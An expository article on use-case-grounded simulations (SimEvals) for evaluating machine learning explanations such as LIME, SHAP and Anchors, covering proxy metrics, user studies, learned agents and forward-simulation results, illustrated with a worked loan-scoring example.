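# Use-case-grounded simulations for evaluating explanations of machine learning models

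## Explanations, proxy measures and user studies

A use-case-grounded simulation tests whether an explanation of a machine learning model helps with a particular job. The researcher replaces the person who would read the explanation with an algorithm, gives it the same information and questions the person would have received, and scores its answers. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. It is useful because researchers have invented far more kinds of explanation than they can practically test on people.

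The model whose outputs need explaining is the base model. Sometimes it is a formula that anyone can read. More often it is a neural network or a collection of hundreds of decision trees, and then good accuracy on test data reveals little about how it reaches its answers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

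### One refused loan, several explanations

Suppose a lender's base model scores applicants on income, existing debt (both in thousands of dollars) and years in the current job. The score is income plus twice the years minus the debt, except that debt stops counting once income reaches 50. The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and three years in the job scores 26, so the lender refuses the loan. The loan officer sees the refusal and the applicant's data but not the formula.

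LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the base model's behaviour around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the base model on each, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. Formally, *g* is the simple model that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *f* is the base model and *π* is the closeness weight. *L* is the squared gap between *f* and *g*, weighted by *π* and summed over the copies. *Ω* penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of features. If all the copies of the refused applicant have incomes below 50, the fit recovers the formula that holds in that region.

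SHAP divides the difference between this applicant's score and a reference score (usually an average over many people) among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Each feature's share is the change in the score when that feature switches from its reference value to the applicant's, averaged over every order in which the features could switch. For example, the reference could be a single applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 10 and five years in the job, who scores 70. Switching income lowers the score by 30 points if debt has not yet switched and by 40 if it has, so income's share is −35. Debt gets −5 and years in the job gets −4, and the three shares add up to the full drop of 44 points.

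LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. A saliency map does the same for an image and shows the scores as bright and dark regions over the pixels.

Anchors produces an if-then rule such that, when the rule holds, the prediction (almost) always stays the same, whatever the other features are. Other explanations consist of cases. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use the most similar record with the same prediction and the most similar record with a different one, which they call a counterfactual example. Other methods instead construct the counterfactual by searching for a small change to the case that flips the prediction.

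| Explanation | What the loan officer would see |
|---|---|
| LIME | Around this applicant: +1 point per thousand of income, −1 per thousand of debt, +2 per year in the job |
| SHAP | Compared with a reference score of 70: income −35, debt −5, years −4 |
| Anchors | If income is at most 40 and years in the job at most 4, refuse |
| Nearest neighbour | A past applicant with income 42, debt 18 and three years in the job: refused |
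| Counterfactual | The same applicant with an income of 50: approved |

A generalised additive model (GAM), by contrast, is a base model that people can read directly. Its prediction is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, and the curves are the explanation. The lender's model is not a GAM, because the effect of debt depends on income, whereas a GAM uses the same debt curve for everyone.

Every row of the table is true of the same model, but the rows treat debt differently. LIME gives a thousand dollars of debt as much weight as a thousand dollars of income, SHAP attributes a small share to debt, and the rule and the counterfactual leave it out. The most useful row for the loan officer depends on the question she has to answer. If the applicant asks whether clearing his debt would get him the loan, the rule shows that it would not. If he asks what income he would need, the counterfactual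 gives 50, while extrapolating from the LIME weights would give 64, because those weights hold only below an income of 50. A use case is a task of this kind, stated as a question with a correct answer.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the possible ways to test which explanation is better into three levels, and much of the field has used their terms since.

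- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users on the real task. If the explanation should help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the researcher measures how well they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when another person explains.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict what the base model will output, whether or not that output is correct.
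- **Functionally grounded** evaluation uses no people. The researcher computes some formal property of the explanation and treats it as a stand-in for quality.

Proxy metrics belong to the functionally grounded level and measure properties of an explanation without reference to a particular use. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches the base model's behaviour, and the gap that LIME minimises is one measure of it. Stability is whether nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. Sparsity is how few features the explanation uses.

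These measures are inexpensive and repeatable, and some are hard to do without, because an explanation that misdescribes the model is a poor basis for any job. But even faithfulness can be difficult to measure. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanations for language-processing models, identifies explanations based on input features as a case where a good metric is very hard to find. A high score also may not help with the question at hand. The LIME weights for the refused applicant are perfectly faithful in his neighbourhood but still lead to the wrong income.

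Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally grounded tests, which rely on proxy measures, were most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the class of model in question. They thought these tests might also suit immature methods or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. On this view, a proxy's credibility depends on earlier human studies. They listed which proxies suit which applications as an open problem.

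### When the easier test gives a different answer

A simplified task with real participants can mislead too. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested the same two styles of explanation on a simplified task and on a real decision. (Their "proxy task" is forward simulation by people, so it is closest to the human-grounded level. They computed no proxy metric.)

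Participants in both experiments saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar, much like the nearest-neighbour examples above. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the forward-simulation experiment, 183 participants (after exclusions) were told the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 participants had to judge the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw its recommendation with an explanation, which was inductive for half the questions and deductive for the other half.

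| | Forward simulation | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Style that more participants preferred | Inductive (62%) | Deductive (63%) |
| Mean trust out of 5, inductive / deductive | 3.55 / 3.40 | 3.44 / 3.68 |
| Accuracy when the AI's explanation or recommendation was wrong, inductive / deductive | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

Preference and trust reversed between the two tasks. Accuracy is a more complicated story. On forward simulation the two styles tied at 64% overall, and they tied again on the questions where the AI's explanation was wrong. On the real decision they did not differ significantly overall either, but when the AI gave a wrong recommendation, participants with inductive explanations were right 15 percentage points more often. A researcher who went by accuracy on the simplified task would therefore have had nothing to choose between them. One who asked participants in the real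 task which style they liked would have picked the one that left them worse at catching errors. (Preferences on the simplified task happened to point to the better style, though hardly for a reason to count on.)

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. Forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, since the task is about the AI, whereas someone judging a plate of food can skim or skip it. This is a conjecture, but a small follow-up is consistent with it. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention, 8 of them preferred the inductive style, as in forward simulation. The study used one everyday task, a simulated AI and small comparison groups, although the team replicated both experiments and got the same main results. It shows that results can fail to carry over from a simplified task to a real one, but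 not how often this happens. The point also applies to simulations, because an algorithm standing in for the participant always processes the explanation, even when a person would skip it.

### Do explanations help people decide?

Explanations helped in the food experiment. Participants were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with an AI's recommendation and 74% with an explanation as well. But the AI alone was about as accurate as participants who had both.

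*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Giving participants an explanation made no significant difference to either result. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations (95% interval 0.51 to 0.73) and 0.65 without (0.52 to 0.78).

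Later papers sometimes misreport the size of this evidence. Guo and colleagues, for example, describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, roughly half of which provided explanations. The meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and an experiment with more than one condition or measure can supply several effect sizes. Of the 370 effect sizes, 142 (38%) involved an explanation.

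The null result is also limited in scope. Vaccaro and colleagues coded explanations only as present or absent, so a rule, a saliency map and a list of similar cases all count as the same thing. The comparison was largely between experiments that also differed in task, participants and AI. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the team suspected interactions, such as between explanation and type of AI, that it had too few studies to detect. An average near zero could mean that explanations never matter, or that some help on some tasks and hurt on others.

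More recent evidence points the other way. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, and found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). They treat this result as exploratory. It does not establish cause, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. Their criteria also exclude simple predictive models and shallow classifiers, which are typical base models for LIME and SHAP on tabular data. The 2024 figures remain more relevant for those models, but a researcher cannot use either analysis to choose an explanation for a given job.

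### The cost of finding out

Answering that takes a user study, which can compare only a limited number of things. The researcher has to recruit and pay participants, and often needs approval from an ethics board. If the task requires specialists, they are expensive and may be scarce. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers with user studies, but it also cites an earlier review in which only about 20% of evaluations of explanations involved people.

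The number of conditions grows quickly. Testing five explanation methods at three settings each, with and without the model's prediction on screen, requires 30 conditions. At 65 people per condition, the number who saw explanations in the food decision experiment, the study would need 1,950 participants. Paying them 5 dollars each, as Buçinca and colleagues did, would cost 9,750 dollars. That is affordable for crowdworkers judging plates of food, but the same design would be infeasible with radiologists or fraud analysts.

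Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that most user studies compare only a few explanation methods, at default settings, and often choose them because they are popular. If none of these methods helps, the study cannot show whether explanations are useless for the task or whether an untested method would have helped.

Proxy metrics are easy enough to compute that researchers can use them to narrow down explanation methods before a user study, but they don't account for the task the explanations are meant to support. Chen and colleagues proposed SimEvals as a way to screen candidate methods before recruiting anyone. In a SimEval, an algorithm learns to answer the questions participants would be asked, using the information they would see. Because it involves no people, it would count as functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez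 and Kim's scheme, even though its questions come from the use case. In Chen and colleagues' example, a researcher starts with four explanation methods and takes the two most promising to a user study.

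## How a simulated evaluation is built

A SimEval begins with decisions that a user study also requires: what to ask, about which model, and what to show participants. The method first appeared in a 2021 workshop paper, *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, in which Chen, Plumb and colleagues divided it into two phases. An algorithm first learns the task from labelled examples, then answers new questions. In the 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues made preparing the examples a separate step, since it takes most of the work, and ran new studies with people to compare against the simulations.

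### What stays fixed and what varies

A simulated evaluation uses the same three components for every explanation it tests. The first is the base dataset, a collection of data points with their true outcomes, such as past loan applicants and whether they repaid. The second is the base model family, the type of model to explain, such as random forests. The researcher trains a base model of that type on the base dataset and runs the explanation methods on it. The third component is a function that returns the use case label, which is the correct answer to one question.

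The lender's base model ignores debt once income reaches 50. Suppose the loan officer has to say whether a refused applicant would get the loan if he cleared his debt. The label function sets the debt to zero, runs the base model again, and returns 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The researcher can do this for thousands of applicants because she can run the base model, which the officer can't. In forward simulation, the label is the base model's output. If the question is about a fault in the training data, the researcher knows the answer because she planted the fault.

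The method therefore suits questions whose answers the researcher can compute or arrange in advance. Chen and colleagues focus on studies that measure how accurately people answer, rather than their trust or response time.

The researcher varies the information content, which is everything a participant would see for one question, such as the data point, the model's prediction and an explanation. An algorithm called the agent takes the participant's place, and the researcher trains a separate agent for each kind of information content. One of them is always a baseline agent that gets no explanation. It gets the data point alone, or with the base model's prediction if the prediction does not give the answer away. Without this baseline, a high score from another agent would be weak evidence that the explanation helped, because the question might be easy to answer from the data. The 30-condition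 study described earlier would need 30 agents plus two baselines, one with the prediction and one without.

Ideally, all the agents would receive explanations of the same base model. This is difficult with a GAM, because it is both the model and the explanation. The SHAP software did not support Chen and colleagues' GAM, so they used another type of base model for LIME, SHAP and Anchors. A difference between the GAM agent and the others could therefore come from the base model rather than the explanation.

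### Turning an explanation into numbers

The first step of a SimEval is to generate observations. An observation is one instance of the information content in a form that an agent can take as input. For a feature attribution on tabular data, the usual encoding lists the features and then their scores, so *d* features give a vector of 2*d* numbers.

The refused applicant's observation is (40, 20, 3, −35, −5, −4), which lists his income, debt and years in the job, followed by their SHAP scores. Without the debt he would score 46, below the 50 he needs, so the label is 0. A second applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 20 and four years in the job scores 33 and is also refused. Without the debt he would score 53, so his label is 1.

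| Information content | First applicant (label 0) | Second applicant (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | (40, 20, 3) | (45, 20, 4) |
| SHAP | (40, 20, 3, −35, −5, −4) | (45, 20, 4, −30, −5, −2) |
| LIME | (40, 20, 3, 1, −1, 2) | (45, 20, 4, 1, −1, 2) |

(In their experiments on census data, Chen and colleagues also rescaled every feature and gave each category, such as each type of job, its own column of zeros and ones.)

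The last three numbers in the LIME row are the same for both applicants, as they would be for any refused applicant whose income is far enough below 50 that LIME's altered copies also stay below 50. Columns that never change cannot help an agent tell applicants apart, so the LIME agent should do no better than the baseline. A loan officer could still use those weights immediately, because someone has told her that they are points per thousand dollars or per year. The agent has no such instructions and can only learn how the columns vary with the label. If the observations came from many lenders with different formulas, the LIME columns would vary and would contain most of the information the agent needs. So the ranking of explanations can depend on whether the researcher uses one base model or many.

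Other explanations need other encodings:

- Anchors gives a rule. A feature with categories gets one extra slot for the value the rule requires, and a continuous feature gets two, for a lower and an upper bound. Three continuous features would take nine numbers in all.
- A GAM gives the height of each curve at the data point, so the encoding is the same as for SHAP.
- A counterfactual is a second data point, which goes after the first.
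- A saliency map is a grid the size of the image. The researcher can stack it on the image as extra colour channels and use an agent built for images.

### Practice and test

In the second step, the agent trains on observations paired with their labels. Chen and colleagues use a neural network that outputs a probability *p* that the label *u* is 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −[*u* log *p* + (1 − *u*) log(1 − *p*)], averaged over the observations. This loss is largest for confident mistakes. For an applicant whose label is 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, while an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

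This step corresponds to the practice round of a user study. In Chen and colleagues' studies, each participant answered 15 practice questions and learned after every five which answers were right. The agents trained on up to 1,000 observations. These numbers are hard to compare because a person already knows what debt is and can read instructions, while the agent has to learn everything from labelled examples. A researcher can, however, train the same agent on 16 observations, then 100, then 1,000, to see how much practice it needs with each explanation.

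In the third step, the test, the participants answered 15 more questions without feedback, and the agents answered 250 new ones. The agent's accuracy on the new questions measures the predictiveness of the information content, which is how well an agent can learn to answer the use case question from it. For forward simulation, the new questions use data points that neither the base model nor the agent was trained on. Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on three splits of the data and averaged the results.

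### Questions about a whole model

The loan officer's question concerns one applicant, so it is a local question. A global question concerns the whole model, for example whether the lender's model ignores debt for high earners. Explanations divide in the same way. LIME and SHAP are local, because they explain one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The content of an observation depends on the combination:

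| | Local question | Global question |
|---|---|---|
| **Local explanation** | The data point and its explanation | A set of data points from one model, each with its explanation |
| **Global explanation** | The data point and the model's one global explanation | The model's one global explanation |

When a global explanation is used to answer a local question, it cannot distinguish between observations from the same base model, because it is the same for all of them. Chen and colleagues point out that the researcher can avoid this problem by using a different base model for each observation.

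A global question requires more than one base model. The answer is a property of the model, so observations from a single lender would all have the same label, and an agent could score 100% by always giving that answer. The researcher needs both lenders whose models ignore debt at high incomes and lenders whose models don't.

She also needs several data points from each. An applicant with an income of 40 has a LIME weight of −1 for debt, but he would have the same weight if debt counted for everyone. To see that it doesn't, she has to compare him with an applicant with an income of 60, whose weight for debt is 0.

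When the question is whether the training data contained a fault, Chen and colleagues build each observation as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the base dataset.
2. With probability one half, plant the fault in it.
3. Train a new base model on the subset.
4. Sample *S* data points from the subset, and compute the model's prediction and an explanation for each.
5. Store the *S* data points, predictions and explanations as one observation, with label 1 if the fault is there and 0 if it isn't.

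The researcher draws every subset from one dataset, so the features are the same throughout, though the models differ. This takes a lot of computing. With 1,000 training observations, 250 test observations and *S* = 1,000, the researcher trains 1,250 base models and computes 1.25 million explanations for each method. Simulation avoids the cost of participants, but for global questions the computing time can be considerable if the base model is slow to train or explain.

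### How an agent reads a set

The data points in such an observation have no natural order. An ordinary neural network that received them end to end would treat each reordering as a new input, and would have to learn from examples that the order is irrelevant. Its input layer would also grow with every data point. (Joining the items end to end can still work, but it takes more training data.)

Chen and colleagues instead use the architecture that Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, designed for inputs of this kind. It has two networks, *φ* and *ρ*. The first converts each item *x* of the set *X* into a list of numbers. The architecture then adds these lists together, and the second network turns the total into an answer:

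*f*(*X*) = *ρ*( Σ *φ*(*x*) ), with the sum over all *x* in *X*.

Addition gives the same total in any order, so the answer cannot depend on the order either.

For the lender, suppose the set has three applicants with incomes of 40, 45 and 60, whose LIME weights for debt are −1, −1 and 0. A suitable *φ* would return (1, 0) for an applicant whose debt affects the prediction and (0, 1) for one whose debt doesn't. The sum is (2, 1), and *ρ* should output yes if both entries are above zero, because the model then uses debt for some applicants but not others. To confirm that the second group are the high earners, *φ* would also have to include some information about income. A SimEval learns *φ* and *ρ* together from the labels, so nobody has to write these rules by hand.

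*Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, explains why the form is general even though it combines items by summing. If the items come from a countable collection, a function ignores order exactly when it can be written in this form. For sets of a fixed size whose items are vectors of real numbers, the form can approximate any continuous function that ignores order as closely as desired. These results guarantee that a suitable *φ* and *ρ* exist, but not that training will find them or that networks of a given size are large enough.

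The agents in the 2022 paper are small. Their *φ* has layers of up to 200 units and reduces each item to 100 numbers, and their *ρ* has layers of 100, 30, 30 and 10 units. When the input is a single data point, there is nothing to add up, so the agent is an ordinary feedforward network. Chen and colleagues could therefore use the same design for local and global questions.

### Hand-written agents before 2022

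Researchers had put algorithms in the place of users before, but nearly always for one paper and one task, and with a rule that they wrote themselves. (An exception is student-teacher evaluation, in which a model trains with the help of explanations to imitate another model.)

The paper that introduced LIME is an early example. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, then labeled a random 25% of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME, it removed the untrustworthy features from the linear approximation and distrusted the prediction if the approximation's output changed. Two of the other methods, random feature selection and greedy removal of influential features, gave no weights. For those, the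 simulated user distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy feature.

LIME did best on both datasets and with every type of classifier, but the different rules account for some of its lead. The random method listed ten features. If a quarter of all features are untrustworthy, the chance that ten random features include at least one untrustworthy one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, so the simulated user was bound to distrust almost every prediction. The rule is reasonable for an explanation without weights, but a more lenient rule would have produced a different score.

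In a second experiment, the simulated user had to choose the better of two classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were informative in the training and validation data but useless in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the validation data but by at least 5 points on the test data. The simulated user looked at explanations of a few predictions, marked every artificial feature that appeared in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method. It did better still when an algorithm selected predictions whose explanations covered many important features without repetition.

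Ribeiro and colleagues then gave people a similar choice between two text classifiers, with 100 participants in each condition, and the methods ranked in the same order as in the simulation. They included the greedy method in this study because of its simulation results. SimEvals are designed for this kind of screening, which Ribeiro and colleagues did six years earlier, although Chen and colleagues do not include their work in the list of earlier agents.

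For Anchors, the hand-written agent predicts the base model's output on new cases. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the agent gives the rule's answer if a new case meets the rule's conditions. With the lender's rule (refuse if income is at most 40 and years in the job at most 4), it would give an answer for an applicant with an income of 38 and two years in the job, but none for an applicant with an income of 45. For comparison, a second agent applies LIME's linear formula if the new case is close to the one LIME explained. The score is precision, the share of answers that are correct. Precision excludes cases without an answer, so a very narrow rule can get a perfect score but rarely be useful.

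Influence functions explain a model through its training data by estimating how the model would change if a given training example were removed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to look for wrong labels. They ranked the training examples by self-influence, which is roughly the error the model would make on an example if it had not trained on it, and selected the highest-ranked ones for inspection. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), this works because other examples support a correct label, whereas the model has to change to fit a wrong one.

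On a set of 4,147 spam and non-spam training emails, checking examples in the order of Koh and Liang's ranking repaired the data with fewer inspections than checking at random or by highest training loss. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) later gave random labels to 10% of a set of handwritten digits and ranked the examples by a closely related measure. Checking the first 20% of the ranked examples would find over 80% of the wrong labels, while checking 20% at random would find about 20% of them.

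These experiments simulate the inspector. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) tested a competing ranking in the same way, with a simulated inspector that goes down the list and corrects every wrong label. A real inspector would miss some, particularly among badly written digits.

The agent with the most detailed rule comes from Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. Their method, ExpO, adds a penalty during training that makes a model easier to approximate with a local linear explanation. To test whether this helps people, they asked participants to bring a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, with a new explanation after each change. The 54 participants who remained after exclusions needed 8.00 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with a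 normally trained one.

The agent did the same task using only the explanations. A purely greedy agent would always choose the feature whose estimated effect is closest to the change still needed, but Plumb and colleagues found that it could get into loops it never left. They made the choice random. If *y* is the current prediction, *t* the target and *cᵢ* the explanation's coefficient for feature *i*, then the feature's score is

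*sᵢ* = −*λ* · | |*cᵢ*| − |*y* − *t*| |

and the agent picks feature *i* with probability exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*). Suppose the price has to rise by 3 and three features have estimated effects of 1, 2.5 and 6. With *λ* = 1 the scores are −2, −0.5 and −3, and the probabilities are about 17%, 77% and 6%. With *λ* = 0 the agent ignores the explanation and each feature has a probability of one third. As *λ* grows, the agent approaches the greedy one.

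Plumb and colleagues cared about which of the two models was easier to work with, and the task was easier with the ExpO model for both the agent and the participants. In their table of earlier work, Chen and colleagues nevertheless mark this agent as not matching people, and do not say why.

### Learned agents and fixed rules

To write a rule, a researcher has to know in advance how someone would use the explanation. For the ExpO task that is easy. For a thousand SHAP explanations from a model that may have trained on faulty data, it isn't, and a poor rule would make a good explanation look useless. A learned agent finds its own way of using the explanation, and the same training procedure works for rules, weights and curves. That removes the problem in the first LIME experiment, where each method's score depended partly on the rule that came with it. (The encoding is still up to the researcher,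 and a poor one can hold an explanation back in much the same way.)

This flexibility means that nobody knows how the agent uses its inputs. The ExpO agent uses only the explanation, and its formula shows exactly how. A SimEval agent also receives the data point, and may succeed by using a pattern that no participant would notice. It may also succeed with an explanation that would mislead a person. If a faulty program reversed the sign of every LIME weight, an agent trained on the reversed weights would learn to correct for the error and score as well as before, but a loan officer who took the weights at face value would be misled. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check candidates for faithfulness and stability too, so proxy metrics are still needed alongside a SimEval.

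Fixed rules also need no training data and can handle tasks with many steps. For example, the ExpO agent acts, gets a new explanation and acts again, whereas a SimEval agent answers a single question. In the workshop paper, Chen and colleagues fitted the ExpO and influence-function agents into their two phases by treating the hand-written rule as what the agent has learned. The 2022 paper suggests a compromise for future work, in which people define strategies for the agent so that it reasons more like them.

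### What the score is for

Chen and colleagues do not claim that participants will be as accurate as the agent, because the simulation leaves out things that affect people, such as cognitive biases and the design of the screen. They advise researchers to choose between candidate explanations based on statistically significant differences between agents, since smaller differences may not carry over to people. For example, if the agents for two explanations score 95% and 93%, the baseline scores 70% and a third explanation scores 71%, researchers would include the first two in the user study and give little weight to which of them scored higher.

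Statistical significance alone is a weak filter because the researcher can generate more test questions at will, so the size of the gap between two agents has to count as well. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points on 250 questions and about 0.2 points on 25,000. With the larger set, a one-point gap becomes significant, but it is no more relevant to people.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) also uses simulations first and then tests the best candidates on people. It aims to find which properties of an explanation, such as faithfulness or robustness, matter for a task. The paper cites a count of more than 100 mathematical definitions of such properties, far too many to compare in user studies.

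The user study will probably expose a useless explanation that passes the screening, but a useful one that fails never reaches a participant, so nobody discovers the mistake. The workshop paper justifies dropping low scorers by arguing that an explanation has to be predictive of the answer before it can help a person. But a low score can also come from the set-up, as when LIME gave every refused applicant the same weights. Before dropping a candidate, a researcher can repeat the simulation with several base models, a different encoding or a larger training set, which costs far less than another user study.

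## Predicting a model's output from an explanation

Forward simulation is the task of predicting the base model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. It is easy to set up because the researcher gets every label by running the model.

A loan officer who has the model can run it to see the decision, but someone outside the lender can't and may need to predict it. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give the example of a future graduate school applicant who studies past applications and their outcomes to work out how the committee would judge her own. For her, the prediction itself is useful. Researchers usually value the task for a different reason. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, value it because someone who can predict a model's output on new inputs presumably understands why the model behaves as it does. On that view, forward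 simulation is another proxy. Unlike sparsity and stability, it has right and wrong answers, but Buçinca and colleagues found that results on it may not carry over to a real decision.

On both views, the explanations should come from cases other than the one being predicted. The future applicant may know the committee's reasons for earlier decisions, but not for one it hasn't made yet. If she had the reasons for her own case, she could probably infer the decision from them without understanding the committee. The studies below differ in whether the participant or agent sees an explanation of the prediction it has to guess, and this affects what their scores mean.

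### What people could predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and more than 2,100 answers. One base model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The explanations were LIME, Anchors and three methods of their own: a similar past case (Prototype), a series of small edits that flips the prediction (Decision Boundary), and a combination of all four (Composite).

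The forward test had four phases:

1. The participant studied 16 examples with the true answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. She predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. She went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. She predicted the output for the same new inputs again.

Participants never saw an explanation of an input whose output they had to predict. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score about 50%. In a second, counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input.

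The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with *p*-values in brackets.

| | Census data, both tests | Film reviews, both tests | Forward test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% |
| LIME | +11.3 (.014) | +1.0 (.834) | +5.7 (.197) |
| Anchors | +5.0 (.234) | +1.7 (.704) | +0.9 (.869) |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 (.271) | −1.9 (.756) | −0.9 (.876) |
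| Prototype | +1.7 (.711) | +3.7 (.421) | −2.6 (.566) |
| Composite | +0.3 (.952) | +3.8 (.486) | −2.1 (.618) |

Chen and colleagues compared their agents with the census column, which they quote as 70.7% with no explanation, 75.8% with Anchors and 81.9% with LIME. Only LIME's gain is statistically significant, and the evidence for it is weaker than its *p*-value suggests, because the first two columns contain ten comparisons. If no method worked, ten independent comparisons would have about a 13% chance of producing at least one *p*-value of .014 or lower. The LIME figure also comes from only 179 answers by a handful of people.

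Another problem with using these numbers for forward simulation is that they mix the forward and counterfactual tests. In the forward test alone, with both datasets combined, LIME's gain is about half as large and not significant.

Participants also rated the explanations, but the ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test. Composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve accuracy on either dataset.

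### The same order from trained agents

Chen and colleagues trained agents on the same census data, giving them LIME explanations, Anchors explanations, or none, and varied the number of training observations. They left out Hase and Bansal's own three methods because none had outperformed the standard ones.

| Explanation | 16 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 81.9% |
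| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The order matches the human results at every training size, and Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that SimEvals can find the explanations that will help people. But each of the agents' observations included the explanation of the prediction they had to guess, an advantage that participants in the forward test lacked. Hase and Bansal had warned against this, pointing out that LIME's display includes a predicted probability, which usually reveals the output. They also criticise three earlier studies for testing people on the same data points that the explanations covered.

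Chen and colleagues, following Hase and Bansal, encoded a display with four parts: the weights of LIME's linear approximation, its intercept, the sum of the weights, and the approximation's prediction for the data point. For the refused loan applicant, that prediction is 26. An agent given this number can ignore the weights and the applicant's income and debt, because it only has to learn that anything under 50 means a refusal.

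Chen and colleagues also ran the agent with the weights alone, and report the results in an appendix:

| Explanation | 16 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, full display | 94.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| SHAP | 94.5% | 97.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| GAM | 89.5% | 96.3% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

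With 1,000 training observations, removing the other three parts of the display lowers the LIME agent's score by 3.7 points, a third of its lead over the agent with no explanation. With 16 observations, it loses two thirds of its lead. Without them, the LIME agent scores below the Anchors agent at 16, 32 and 100 observations, though only by about three points, which is not much more than the error over three splits of the data. So for most training sizes, LIME's advantage over Anchors depended on the extra parts of the display.

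SHAP values also leak the model's output, though less visibly. They always add up to the difference between the output and the reference score, which was −44 for the refused applicant. With a reference score of 70 and a threshold of 50, the model refuses any applicant whose values add up to less than −20. Chen and colleagues mention this property as a known way to reach near-perfect accuracy, and list SHAP and GAM as promising candidates for forward simulation. The agent's 99.3% accuracy does show that SHAP values contain the information needed to predict the output. A loan officer could use it too if someone told her to add up the values, but she would learn nothing about how the model treats debt.

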